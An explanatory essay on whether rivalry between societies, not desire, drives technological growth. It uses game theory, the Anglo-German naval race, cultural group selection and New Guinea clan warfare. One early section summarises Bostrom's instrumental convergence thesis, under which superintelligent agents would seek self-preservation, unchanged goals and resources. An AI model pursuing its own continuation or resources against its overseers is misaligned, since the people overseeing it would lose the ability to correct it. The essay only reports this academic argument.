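# Competitive selection as a cause of technological growth that nobody chose

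## What does it mean to say that competition, and not desire, drives technology?

Technological capability is what a society can do with its technology, whether or not it wants to. Capability has grown enormously since people began to farm some ten thousand years ago. The familiar explanation is that people wanted food, warmth, health and comfort, and invented things to supply them. Some political scientists, economists, philosophers and researchers of cultural evolution argue instead that societies keep raising their capability because rivals conquer, absorb or outgrow those that do not. On this account, capability would rise even if hardly anyone wanted it, and the long-run direction of technological change would depend little on anyone's choices.

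"Technology" is used here as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) uses it in *The Future of Humanity*, to mean all the useful know-how that people can pass on through culture. It includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors and machine guns. It also includes tax offices and drilled armies, which matters because much of what helps one society outdo another is organisation.

Suppose two farming valleys, Esk and Tarn, lie on either side of a ridge where people from both graze their animals. About ten thousand people live in each valley, on crops watered only by rain. Irrigation canals would let a valley support twice as many, but people would have to dig and dredge through every dry season, standing water would bring more fever, and an overseer would decide whose field gets the water. If nearly everybody in both valleys would rather live without canals, would the valleys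 end up with them anyway?

### Wanting technology as a means

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else. Hardly anyone has a final goal of filling out a tax return, but people with very different aims all do it because the trouble that follows from not doing it would get in the way of most of those aims. The example comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a paper about what very intelligent machines would be likely to do. Its "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some instrumental goals serve so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and acquiring resources.

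Bostrom calls the technological item on that list "technological perfection". At its simplest, it means finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into outputs that the agent values. An agent that needs to build things, for instance, has a reason to want engineering that yields more kinds of structure, faster and more reliably, from less material and energy. The agent has to weigh such gains against the resources and effort needed to get the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with the technology it already has, so agents need not all pursue the same fixed end point, even though the name suggests one.

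Whether a technology is worth having also depends on whose values are used to judge it. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but Bostrom points out that the Luddite handloom weavers who expected the machines to make their skills worthless may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose them. He concludes that technological perfection is a widely shared instrumental goal only in a special sense, which requires considering the technology within a particular social setting and judging its costs and benefits by the final values of specified agents.

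This qualification makes the thesis easier to defend but weaker. For human societies, it is now close to the claim that agents seek whatever technology serves them on balance, which isn't enough to predict that a society will want more technology. Bostrom makes a firmer prediction only for a superintelligent agent without serious rivals. Such an agent would probably want space travel and very capable manufacturing whatever its goals were, though Bostrom also lists reasons it might leave some technologies alone.

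The example of the weavers should also caution those who say that nobody wanted a technology. A society is not one agent, so "nobody wanted it" is as imprecise as "society wanted it". If a few landowners in Tarn would profit from canals and have the power to make others dig them, the landowners' desire is enough to explain the canals, even though the diggers did not want them.

### Losing out for lack of it

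The explanation so far can be called the instrumental route to capability, in which an agent with the power to act sees that a technology would serve its ends and gets it. On the competitive route, a technology can spread even if no agent wants it for anything it could do in a world without rivals, because those who lack it lose out to those who have it. In Esk and Tarn, this could happen by elimination, imitation or precaution.

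Elimination depends least on anyone's motives. Suppose Tarn digs canals only because its headman happens to like public works. Within a few generations Tarn has twenty thousand people, and when the two valleys fight over the ridge, it can send twice as many people as Esk. Esk loses the pasture and then its upper fields. Some of its families leave, others marry into Tarn, and settlers from Tarn dig canals on Esk's land. A century later both valleys have canals, although nobody in Esk was ever persuaded to want them and the people of Tarn may dislike the dredging as much as their great-grandparents would have. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi explains the spread of farming similarly. Farmed land fed more people than foraged land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and foragers moved, died or took up farming, even though early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased.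 Assadi offers this as a plausible reading of the evidence, and uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

Elimination produces selection, a change in the make-up of a population because some variants survive, spread or are copied more than others. Two valleys are too few to show it, because the weather could have decided a single conquest. If the same conflict occurs across fifty ridges and the valleys with canals win on forty of them, there is a more systematic cause.

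Esk can avoid conquest by imitating Tarn. Its people watch Tarn grow, see how the quarrel over the pasture is likely to end, and dig canals of their own. This is also selection, through copying instead of death, but here the competitive route is harder to tell from the instrumental one. Perhaps Esk's people copied because they feared for the ridge, or perhaps they saw Tarn's full granaries and came to want the same. Mokyr (2018), an economic historian who has himself used evolutionary models, is cautious about the comparison with biology. He accepts that culture undergoes a kind of selection, but only because people can decide what to believe and which knowledge to take up. He thinks the history of technology is so unlike biological evolution that the analogy could mislead as much as it enlightens. Assadi also seems to see more choice and mimicry in the modern world than displacement of some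 societies by others. Widespread copying is therefore weak evidence for the competitive route until someone shows why people copied.

Precaution can lead both valleys to dig canals before either has lost or copied anything. While neither has canals, the elders of Esk reason that if Tarn digs, Esk will lose the ridge. The elders of Tarn reason the same way about Esk, and both valleys start digging in the same spring. This is the quickest form of the pressure because it requires only foresight, not a war or a famine. It also leaves the least evidence: a later historian would find two valleys that took up irrigation at about the same time and lived in peace, and might well conclude that they had wanted the grain.

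The elders do want canals as a means to keeping the pasture, so precaution is in a sense another case of the instrumental route. It differs in where the reason comes from, which we can test by taking away the rival and checking whether the reason remains. With Tarn gone, Esk's elders would have no use for canals, but a landowner who wants to sell grain would still want them. Bostrom makes the same distinction in a note, where he says that some present-day reasons for developing technology, such as those that come from unwanted arms races, would not apply to an agent without rivals.

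Bostrom describes several of these pressures elsewhere, with approval. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) observes that a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade it, part of its population may emigrate, foreign technology may filter in, and the example of more flourishing neighbours may inspire reform or revolution. In a shorter essay also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom says more bluntly that when a country or culture in the past adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. Bostrom counts such processes as protection against bad government, and they may be that for the subjects of a ruinous regime. The people of Esk would see them differently, because they were not badly governed and only disliked dredging.

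### Where more capability would lead

Either route, if it continued long enough, might lead to technological maturity, a state in which a civilization has nearly all physically attainable capabilities. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the role this idea plays in the study of threats to humanity's future, where an influential definition treats failure to reach maturity as a catastrophe. They point out that a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress would then count as a catastrophe, and they doubt that many people would agree. They also see in this literature an apparent commitment to technological determinism, roughly the view that technology follows its own course and people can do little to change it.

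The complaint about values does not weaken the competitive argument, because that argument is a prediction, and people can accept it without welcoming the outcome. Bostrom, for a similar reason, prefers the term technological "development" to "progress", since greater capability does not by definition make things better. The charge of determinism is a stronger objection. Anyone who expects capability to keep rising whatever people prefer needs to explain what drives the increase, and competition is the leading candidate.

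The best-known statement of this expectation is Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture. According to the conjecture, if people never effectively give up research and development, they will sooner or later gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, though they may not use it. Decisions about research funding affect which capabilities arrive sooner, but Bostrom thinks the neglected ones arrive too, either by some indirect path or because general advances in instruments and understanding make them so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

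Bostrom says the conjecture is not true by definition and describes two ways it could fail. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult to achieve that no amount of effort would be enough. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research continues.

The conjecture requires only that effort continue, whether the motive is curiosity, greed, public spirit or fear of the neighbours. Competition mainly supports the "if" clause, by giving a reason to think that effort will not cease. According to Bostrom, for humanity to give up technological development on purpose, enough people would have to become unwilling to pursue it, the decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement, and it would have to hold for tens of thousands of years and beyond. Competition makes each of these conditions harder to meet. Even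 if Esk and Tarn swear an oath against canals and keep it, a third valley downstream may still build them.

The term "singleton" describes a world without a third valley, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level and no serious rival. In Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain. The idea is broader than world government. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify, and so could a single moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton may allow plenty of competition among its members, but it can also stop it. If one council ruled both valleys and nobody lived beyond them, competition could not lead to canals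 unless the council allowed it. Otherwise, canals would be built only if the council or those it answered to had a use for them.

### What a defender of the argument has to show

So far the story of Esk and Tarn shows only that competition could drive technological growth. To explain real history or make a forecast, we also have to show that societies have lost land, people or independence that they would have kept with some technology they lacked. Showing that capable societies tend to survive is not enough, because something else may explain both their technology and their survival. Good soil, for example, might have given Tarn both its canals and its victory, and it would then be a mistake to credit the victory to the canals.

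The competitive pressure must also be strong enough to overcome whatever opposes it. Custom, religion, law and distaste all discourage canals in Esk, and a steep enough ridge would let its people act on them for a very long time. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would seem to make them more competitive. None of these countries has disappeared as a result. Pressure that takes a thousand years to have an effect may be real but still explain very little about any given century.

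Competitive pressure does not necessarily favour technology. Tarn might have beaten Esk with a larger alliance, harsher discipline or higher birth rates, or by burning Esk's barns, and selection would then have spread those things instead of canals. Even where technology decides the contest, selection favours the technology that helps against neighbours, which may be a small part of what the completion conjecture covers. Rivalry can also remove reasons for building. Bostrom gives the example of a latecomer to space who finds that competitors already hold everything within reach, and admits that strategic considerations complicate the usual instrumental reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

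Finally, the pressure has to last, but competition can end itself. The valleys might merge, find a way to keep an agreement, or ruin each other, or Tarn might win. If Esk was its only neighbour, the conquest that spread the canals to both valleys also removed the rival that gave Tarn a reason to keep dredging them.

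## How can rivals end up building what none of them wants?

The elders of Esk and Tarn dug canals in the same spring because each valley's elders had worked out what the other valley might do. Their views on fever and dredging had not changed. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets us check reasoning like theirs and see when it leads to digging.

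### Two games about arming

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to arm or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below show how much each state likes each result, with A's number first. If both arm, they are as evenly matched as before, but poorer.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Arming is better for A whatever B does. If B holds back, arming gives A 4 instead of 3, and if B arms, it gives A 1 instead of 0. B faces the same payoffs, so both arm and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both held back. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is the simplest multipolar trap, in which each of several rivals has a best choice that leaves all of them worse off. Trust doesn't solve this, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains a point by arming.

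Changing one payoff produces a different game. If a state that arms alone gets only 2, because weapons are expensive and it has little use for anything it could seize, then holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back (3 instead of 2). Arming is still the best reply to a rival that arms. Mutual restraint and mutual arming are therefore both stable, since neither state gains by changing course alone. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but lose it if one runs off after a rabbit.

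In a stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. If A believes that B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 3p to A on average, and arming is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than a half. If being the only unarmed state means ruin, worth −4 instead of 0, p has to be more than five sixths. Two states that both like mutual restraint best, but each think the other only 80 per cent likely to hold back, will then both arm.

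In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that this fear of being exploited contributes most to the problem. He illustrates it with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a safety margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

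Officials can also mistake one game for the other. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if Russia alone did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would be no better or worse off, despite spending a good deal of money, so the balance favoured building. The memorandum left out the possibility that neither would build. This omission would not have changed the advice in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a stag hunt it would have hidden the one case in which holding back was the better choice.

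Rivals can sustain restraint even in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they face it repeatedly. Suppose each state holds back every year until the other arms, and then arms for good. A state that breaks the peace gains one point that year and loses two in every later year, so cheating loses more than it gains on average if each year has more than a one in three chance of being followed by another. This assumes that the cheated state notices and survives. If a surprise attack could destroy it, it may never be able to retaliate.

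### The security dilemma

These games don't explain why a state that only wants to be left alone would expect the worst of its neighbour. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced this to groups living alongside each other with no authority above them. Each group worries that others may attack or dominate it, so it acquires power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and a vicious circle begins. Herz thought human societies had faced this problem throughout history, and that the atomic standoff of 1950 was its extreme form.

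In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Jervis observes that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. But a navy built to protect a state's shipping can also raid other coasts and cut off other countries' trade. Good intentions only partly solve the problem, because no government can bind its successors, and other states have to consider who might command the fleet in twenty years.

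Leaders make the problem worse when they assume that everyone can see how peaceful they are. They then take any objection to their weapons as proof of hostility. But leaders can also make the opposite mistake. Jervis thinks the British did so in the 1930s, when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement would satisfy. A government can't use a theory that explains hostility by fear to work out whether a particular rival is afraid.

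The dilemma is worse at some times than others, and Jervis explains much of the difference with two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose £50 spent on defence offsets £100 of new forces on the other side. If one state adds £100 of arms, its rival can answer with £50, the first state with £25, and so on, and the total never exceeds £200. If attack has the advantage and offsetting £100 costs £200, each reply is twice as large as the last, and the contest continues until one side runs out of money or backs down. An advantage for attack also gives each side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

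The other variable is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Fortifications are easy to classify because they can shelter an army but can't occupy a neighbour's land. Most weapons are harder. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Where the distinction is clear, it can remove the reason for an arms race. Jervis argued that submarine-launched missiles were of little use against the other side's submarines, so each superpower could build as many as it liked without the other needing to respond. Critics at the time replied that the side with more missiles might still seem more resolute, giving the other a reason to keep up.

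Together the variables give four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors, and arms races are likely | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states may all be able to feel reasonably safe |
| **They can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

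Jervis thinks most periods of history have come closest to the case in which offensive and defensive arms look alike but defence has the advantage. Europe before 1914 looked more like the doubly dangerous case, mainly because Bismarck's quick victories had wrongly persuaded people that attack was the stronger course. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if governments had understood their weapons, they would have been in the doubly stable case. Rivals can therefore arm against each other because of false beliefs about technology, which a purely technical account of the period would miss.

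### Britain and Germany at sea

Fleets are especially hard to classify as offensive or defensive. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is the standard example of an arms race, in which rivals build up capability mainly in response to one another, but it fits that definition less neatly than people usually assume.

Under its naval laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany planned a fleet with two capital ships, the largest class of warship, for every three of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, expected this fleet to deter Britain from war and coerce it into accepting Germany as an equal global empire (Bönker 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). In 1904, Britain had 39 battleships built or under construction and Germany had 24 (Brose, *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*).

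In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*. It was 50% heavier and three knots faster than the best battleships of a few years earlier, and it had ten twelve-inch guns where they typically had four. It made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany adopted the new type the same year, at a rate of three large ships a year, and in 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. The British feared that Germany was secretly building even faster, and after a public panic in 1909 they began a massive building programme of their own.

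When war broke out in 1914, Germany had 26 of the new battleships and battle cruisers (fast ships with similar guns but thinner armour) in service or under construction. Bönker puts the British total at 45, while Brose's figures give 37. Ten years of building had hardly changed the balance, since Britain had about 1.6 battleships for each German one in 1904 and either 1.7 or 1.4 of the new ships for each German one in 1914.

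But it had cost a great deal. Brose's figures show naval spending rising between 1904 and 1913 from £10.7 million to £23.8 million in Germany, and from £36.8 million to £48.8 million in Britain. The raw totals exaggerate Britain's lead, because the British budget included pensions, the coastguard and the higher cost of a volunteer force. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, gave Parliament fairer figures for 1911–12 of £21½ million for Germany and £36¼ million for Britain (Hansard, 1912). The ships also became much more expensive. Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4* gives the price of *Dreadnought* as £1.85 million and that of HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, planned six years after *Dreadnought*'s launch, as £4 million.

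So both countries paid heavily and ended up roughly where they had started, as in the outcome of the arming game where each gets 1. Both were also afraid. Germans worried that the Royal Navy would destroy their fleet in harbour without warning, as it had destroyed Denmark's at Copenhagen in the Napoleonic Wars, while British readers bought novels about a German invasion. The spending and fear make it look as if the two countries stumbled into a race that neither wanted.

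Many historians disagree because they think Germany did want the naval race. Seligmann (2016), in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage*, points to secret internal documents in which the German leadership said plainly that the fleet was meant to challenge British sea power. Tirpitz calculated that 60 German battleships would force Britain to have at least 90, which it could neither pay for nor crew. He was betting that Britain would give up, but it built more ships than Germany and kept making them bigger, faster and better armed, so the race he had planned in numbers became one in quality as well.

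Some revisionist historians doubt that Britain was building mainly against Germany. They argue that France and Russia worried the Royal Navy far more, and that the Admiralty used public alarm about Germany to get money from the Treasury. Seligmann replies that Japan had destroyed the Russian navy by 1905, and that by August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 modern battleships and stationed them facing Germany. Bönker's chronology partly supports both sides. France, Russia and the defence of the empire shaped British building more than Germany did until well after 1906, but Germany had become a primary concern by 1908. If that is right, *Dreadnought* was not mainly an answer to Tirpitz, and the later years best fit the definition of an arms race.

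The failed negotiations are the best evidence of which game the two governments were playing. In 1909 Germany offered to build more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in any war on the continent. Britain wanted the slowdown first and refused to make a promise that would have let Germany defeat France and Russia. Talks ended in 1912 with the same disagreement. In a stag hunt, inspectors who could count the ships in each yard would have largely solved the problem. Here they would have helped little, because the two governments disagreed about what the balance of power ought to be, and each thought the other's preferred balance dangerous. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, since the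 German navy was directed against Britain, but Germany's colonies and trade were also vulnerable to Britain.

Both countries could have saved money by keeping the same ratio with fewer ships, and the arming game explains this waste. But they also wanted different ratios, so no agreement could have given both what they wanted.

Both countries contained groups with different interests, which a payoff table leaves out when it treats each country as a single player. Bönker describes shipbuilding industries, navy leagues, newspapers and political parties that had their own reasons for wanting a large fleet, much as the landowners of Tarn might have wanted canals. In Germany, Tirpitz could block agreements that chancellors and most civilian diplomats supported.

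Naval capability rose during the race. Navies that had expected to fight at 5,000 to 10,000 yards were preparing by 1914 to fight at 12,000 to 16,000, and Germany developed better range-finding to make up for having fewer ships. But much of the underlying technology, including steam turbines and better steel, came from a broader industrial transformation. Brose describes technology as the engine of the arms competition and national rivalries as its fuel. The race is good evidence that rivals adopt available technology faster and on a larger scale than they otherwise would, but weaker evidence that rivalry produced the underlying knowledge.

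### Moloch

The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the phrase "multipolar trap" in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for the destructive logic these traps share. The essay describes competitions to maximise one thing in which somebody discovers that sacrificing another value brings an advantage. Competitors must then make the same sacrifice, and eventually everyone has lost the value and nobody is ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* counts fourteen examples in Alexander's essay, including bidders who massively overpay at an auction and fishermen who would all benefit from filters but fail to agree on them because they cannot punish those who refuse.

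Spare resources, physical limits and coordination all limit these traps, but Alexander expects technology to weaken each of them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, calls this too pessimistic and suggests that much of the reason for gloom would disappear if people were 95 per cent selfish rather than wholly selfish. Whether such a small change is enough depends on the payoffs. In the first arming game it isn't, because a state would do better to hold back only if it valued a point for its rival at more than a third of a point for itself. If arming alone scored 3.1 points instead of 4, though, a five per cent concern for the other side would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. A little concern for a rival can therefore remove a weak temptation to arm, but the temptation in the naval race was not weak.

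In a public talk in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a different criticism, arguing that the essay does not adequately separate two problems. One is what he calls negative-sum dynamics, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. For example, two states with oversized arsenals would both rather have smaller ones and spend the savings elsewhere. Both therefore have a reason to seek an agreement, though Carlsmith concedes that reaching one may be very hard.

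Competition can also put good values at a disadvantage, even when it creates no waste that all the competitors would like to avoid. Carlsmith imagines locust-like agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Anyone who wants to keep some resources for another purpose may fall behind them, and can't propose a truce, because the locusts are already doing what they like best. More ordinary agents might have an edge because they are willing to lie or steal when their rivals are not. Such cases violate the strategy-stealing assumption that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy and so suffer no built-in disadvantage.

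The criticism is fair, as one of the essay's central claims shows. Alexander argues that when one competitor gains by giving up a value they all share, the others must give it up too or lose their places to less scrupulous rivals. Competitors who give up the value reluctantly still hold it and would sign a treaty that let them act on it again, but the rivals who replace them may never have held it, in which case they would have no reason to sign.

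The arming game describes only reluctant competitors. It has the same two states, with the same preferences, before and after they choose, so it can explain why states arm when they would rather not, but not which states will exist a century later. A payoff of 0 might stand for a humiliating treaty or for the end of the state. A would reason the same way in both cases, but the consequences for the world would be very different. If states that hold back only become poorer, reluctant states survive and will disarm when they can trust each other, but if states that hold back disappear, the only ones left are those that armed, including any that wanted to arm.

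## How does selection among societies work, and how fast?

To find out which states will still exist in a century, we have to follow a whole population of societies and see which ones last. Schmookler's *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984) does this with a thought experiment about several tribes within reach of one another, with no authority above them. If all the tribes choose peace, all can live in peace. But suppose one tribe wants to conquer and the rest choose peace.

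### The parable of the tribes

Schmookler describes four things that can happen to the peaceful tribes. The aggressor may destroy a tribe and settle on its land (destruction), or conquer it and remake it to serve the conquerors (absorption and transformation). A tribe may flee to a remote and undesirable place, and its old homeland becomes part of the growing empire (withdrawal). Or it may defend itself successfully, but it has to match the aggressor's power to do so, and it adopts whatever organisation or weapons made the aggressor dangerous (imitation). Schmookler argues that all four outcomes spread "the ways of power".

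Withdrawal fits the argument least well. A tribe that flees keeps its peaceful customs, so the ways of power spread over more land but not to more societies. The tribe is safe in its refuge only as long as no stronger society wants it.

The parable requires much less hostility than the arming games did. A single tribe can end the peace, because "anyone can impose upon all the necessity for power". If each of fifty tribes has a 2 per cent chance of turning to conquest in any generation, the chance that none of them does so for three generations is 0.98^150, or about 5 per cent. So a conqueror is likely to appear within a lifetime or so, even if nearly every tribe is peaceful nearly all the time.

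Schmookler calls the outcome inevitable, which is too strong. The peaceful tribes might form an alliance, beat the aggressor and then disarm. Schmookler could answer that an alliance able to do this is a new form of power, and that the tribes will need it again. But that answer depends on how often aggressors appear and how long the alliance's habits last between wars. Schmookler also doesn't say in the parable how long the ways of power take to spread.

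### Three conditions and a growth rate

Selection among societies needs variation, differential success and transmission. Societies have to differ, and the differences have to affect which societies survive, grow or attract imitators. The differences also have to last and pass from parents to children, from a village to the settlements it founds, or from one society to another that copies it. If every generation in Tarn abandoned the canals and had to reinvent irrigation, there would be no transmission.

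Transmission is the most disputed of these. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) reports the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that people learn from many members of their community and from their own experience, so a cultural trait often has no clear parent. Without lines of descent, selection has little to act on. The objection is good when the trait is one person's skill, such as a potter's way of firing clay, but weaker for a canal network, a legal code or a tax office, which can outlast everyone who works with it. Researchers have also traced the political organisation of Austronesian-speaking peoples along the family tree of their languages and found that it mostly changed in small steps, as we would expect if societies inherited their institutions and altered them a little at a time.

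The speed of selection depends on how large the advantage is. Suppose 1 per cent of a region's people live in societies with canals, and these societies grow 1 per cent a year faster than the rest. The ratio of canal people to others starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.01 each year. The two groups are equal when

1.01^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 462 years.

If the advantage is instead 1 per cent per generation of 25 years, it takes 462 generations, or about 11,500 years, which is longer than people have farmed. With an advantage of 10 per cent a year, it would take only 48 years.

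Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so selection works the same way whether the region's population is growing or shrinking. It is easy to miss at first, because canal people in the first example are still only 9 per cent of the population after 231 years, half the time they need to equal everyone else in number. The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts for centuries and that there are enough societies for luck to average out. If the original 1 per cent all live in one valley, a single flood could end the process.

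### Cultural group selection

Work that benefits a whole valley may burden the people who do it. Everybody in Tarn has to dig, but a household that stays at home gets the water anyway. Idle households therefore do better than their neighbours, and if people copy those who are doing well, the canals will silt up. But valleys full of diggers do better than other valleys. Digging can spread only if competition between valleys has a stronger effect than the temptation to stay at home within each one.

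Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an environmental scientist, developed the theory of cultural group selection to explain how this could happen. In this theory, customs or institutions spread because the groups that have them outlast other groups, absorb them or are imitated by them. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, trace the idea to Darwin, who thought that a tribe with many loyal, obedient and courageous members would defeat most others. They think the argument fails for genes, because people who move or marry between groups soon make the groups genetically alike. But cultural differences can survive this mixing if newcomers copy the local majority and locals punish rule-breakers. A man from Esk who marries into Tarn digs because everyone around him digs and Tarn fines those who don't.

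The theory has a simple mathematical condition. Let F be the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups, as opposed to between members of the same group. Let B be what the trait adds to a group's success, and C what it costs an individual compared with other members. The trait spreads if

B/C > (1 − F)/F.

If F is 0.01, the benefit to the group has to be more than 99 times the individual cost. If F is 0.1, it has to be more than nine times the cost, and if F is 0.5, it only has to exceed the cost. Surveys of neighbouring peoples suggest that F is about ten times as large for culture as for genes, so selection between groups has much more scope to act on culture.

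In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), Handley and Mathew looked for evidence of this among herders in Kenya by surveying the beliefs and willingness to cooperate of 759 people from nine clans in four ethnic groups. People were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose culture was closer to their own, as the theory predicts. But this may be only because people find it easier to deal with strangers whose customs they know, and a survey of living people can't show one group replacing another.

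The epidemiologist Daniel Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, calls it irrefutable that larger, better organised groups with better technology have displaced others, citing the replacement of foraging by farming and the colonisation of the Americas. But Smith doubts the psychology behind cultural group selection. In experiments, people rarely follow the majority blindly when cooperation is costly. They tend to copy whoever earns most, which often makes them more selfish. Smith also thinks that people judge their group's rules and redesign them to suit their own interests where they can.

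This criticism weakens the theory more as an explanation of human altruism than as an explanation of canals. Tarn's canals work whether its people dig out of loyalty or fear of a fine. But if a few landowners designed the fines for their own profit, competition between valleys explains only why their scheme spread. Smith also discusses a version of the theory that requires no particular psychology, in which rivalry sustains institutions that burden their members. Without the rivalry, these institutions would probably become simpler and less burdensome. If so, some of the capability that competition builds may disappear when the competition ends.

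### Clan extinctions in New Guinea

Elimination can spread customs at a useful speed only if groups die out fairly often. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson tested this with ethnographers' records of warfare in New Guinea, where clans fought each other with no state to stop them. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* reports their finding that clans typically died out after losing a war to a neighbour, when most of their members scattered and joined other clans where they had relatives. Among the Mae Enga, one of the best-documented peoples, 18 per cent of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. In the other groups the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7 per cent.

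Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that extinction at such rates could spread one useful trait to most groups in a region within 500 to 1,000 years. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose 1 per cent of clans start with some custom. Clans without it die out at the observed rate, clans with it never do, and the survivors divide to fill the empty land. The time until half of the clans have the custom is as follows.

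| Clans lacking the custom that die out per generation | Time to spread from 1% to half of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest observed rate) | about 7,100 years |
| 16.7% (median) | about 630 years |
| 18% (Mae Enga) | about 580 years |
| 31.3% (highest) | about 310 years |

This is close to a best case, since no custom protects a clan completely. If the custom only reduced a clan's risk from 17.7 to 15.7 per cent per generation, it would need about 4,800 years. Most clans might still die violently, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the custom.

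The records also contain little about which customs were winning, as Richerson and colleagues acknowledge. The study therefore shows how fast selection could have worked, but not that it pushed New Guinea's clans in any particular direction. The winning custom is clearer in another of their examples, the Nuer and Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan. The Nuer's rules about bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family gives to the bride's, held together larger tribes than the Dinka had, so the Nuer could put more men into a fight. They therefore expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many Dinka families survived and became Nuer.

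Turchin argues that war was the main cause of the growth of large states, and he sees New Guinea as an apparent counterexample. By one estimate, 35 per cent of Mae Enga men there died from causes related to war, and New Guinea has had farming for almost as long as the Middle East, yet no large states formed. Turchin attributes this to the scale of the fighting. Clans often died out, but they fought other clans that shared their language and most of their customs, so little changed when one replaced another. Whole peoples rarely disappeared, and the island still has more than a thousand languages. Turchin thinks mountains and dense forest protected them. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, speakers of Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic languages, and then Russians, spread in turn over thousands of kilometres.

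This explanation is plausible, but it makes the competitive argument harder to apply. To judge how strongly selection favours new capabilities, we need to know how much killing there is, whether the groups that fight differ in ways that matter, and whether the winners can hold what they take. A commenter on Turchin's article suggested another explanation, that root crops are harder than grain for tax collectors to find and store, so New Guinea may have lacked something that states need besides war.

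Frequent elimination of groups can even slow the growth of capability. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* describes a model of small Stone Age groups in which local extinctions reduce the variety of tools and the rate at which changes accumulate, much as fewer innovations would. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why toolmaking changed so little for long periods, without assuming that the toolmakers were less intelligent. Their model follows traits that neither help nor harm a group, so it doesn't show that useful inventions would disappear as easily, though an invention that only one small group knows is at risk however useful it is.

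### Copying and moving

Societies can change much faster by copying their neighbours than by replacing them. Suppose the people of each valley observe one other valley, chosen at random, each year. If they have no canals and the other valley does, there is a 10 per cent chance that they build their own. Canals then spread from 1 per cent to half of all valleys in a little under fifty years, without any conquest. Boyd and Richerson reached a similar conclusion in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, using a mathematical model of imitation between groups. Their model also lets useful norms from different groups combine. Conquest is less selective, because it tends to spread a winner's customs as a package, including those that had nothing to do with winning.

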